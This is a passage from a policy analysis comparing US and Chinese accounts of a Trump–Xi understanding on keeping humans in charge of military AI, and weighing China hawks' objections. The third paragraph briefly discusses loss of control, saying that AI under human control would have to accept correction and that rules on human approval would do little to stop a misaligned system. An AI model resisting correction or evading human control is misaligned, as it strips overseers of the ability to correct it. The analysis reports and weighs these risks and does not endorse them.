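| Military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |
| Guardrails | Both leaders agreed to have some, without defining them | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Not part of the agreement Bessent described | Xi said the two countries should ensure it |
| Next step | None specified | Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks |

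The Chinese record attributes the passage on AI to Xi, but describes a plan for stable relations as something "the two sides agreed". Beijing may have wanted to give Xi the credit, or it may not consider itself bound by anything Trump and Bessent described. The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, but without a joint text the United States would struggle to hold China to his version.

Xi's sentence comes closer than Bessent's to addressing loss of control. AI that "always remains under human control" would have to accept correction in a company's data centre as well as on a battlefield. Bessent described a rule about what commanders may delegate. Like the red lines that national-security professionals supported, that rule would do little to stop a misaligned system. It might not prevent ordinary mistakes either, since humans were involved at every step when a chatbot's error almost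 led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

Bessent also gave two versions of the rule. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

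The new understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement but contains fewer identifiable commitments by the two governments. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put something in writing.

### Whether hawks object to the danger or the partner

Bessent defended the understanding by saying that competition with China had "nothing to do" with whether a human should approve a major operation. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He treated the danger of machines acting without human approval as a matter for agreement, and the danger of misuse by China as a reason to win the competition. Reporters also asked him about a dispute inside the administration over chip restrictions, on which he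 had earlier differed with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

China hawks in Congress were also focused on chips. The export-control law that John Moolenaar wanted neither supports nor rejects what Trump and Xi said about human control. Joni Ernst argued against a pause because China would not join it, which is an objection to China as a partner. She evidently accepted that there was danger, since she wanted stronger safeguards.

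The US-China commission's 2024 complaints about Beijing's conduct in safety talks were also objections to China as a partner. Mahnken had doubts about China as a partner too, but his worry that safety work could slow America down would apply whatever China did.

Some hawks and defence analysts, including Beall and CNAS, want talks with Beijing even though they distrust it. Beall would accept limits near superintelligence only if they can be verified, so better inspection technology could change what he is willing to accept.

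Trump might not change his mind even if inspectors could prove that China was keeping its word. In September he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. That is an objection to the limits themselves. Two months later he favoured joint guardrails, but he had also told the leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. A guardrail that did not hurt American companies would satisfy both statements. A hawk like Ernst, who objects only to China as a partner, could in principle accept a much stricter one.
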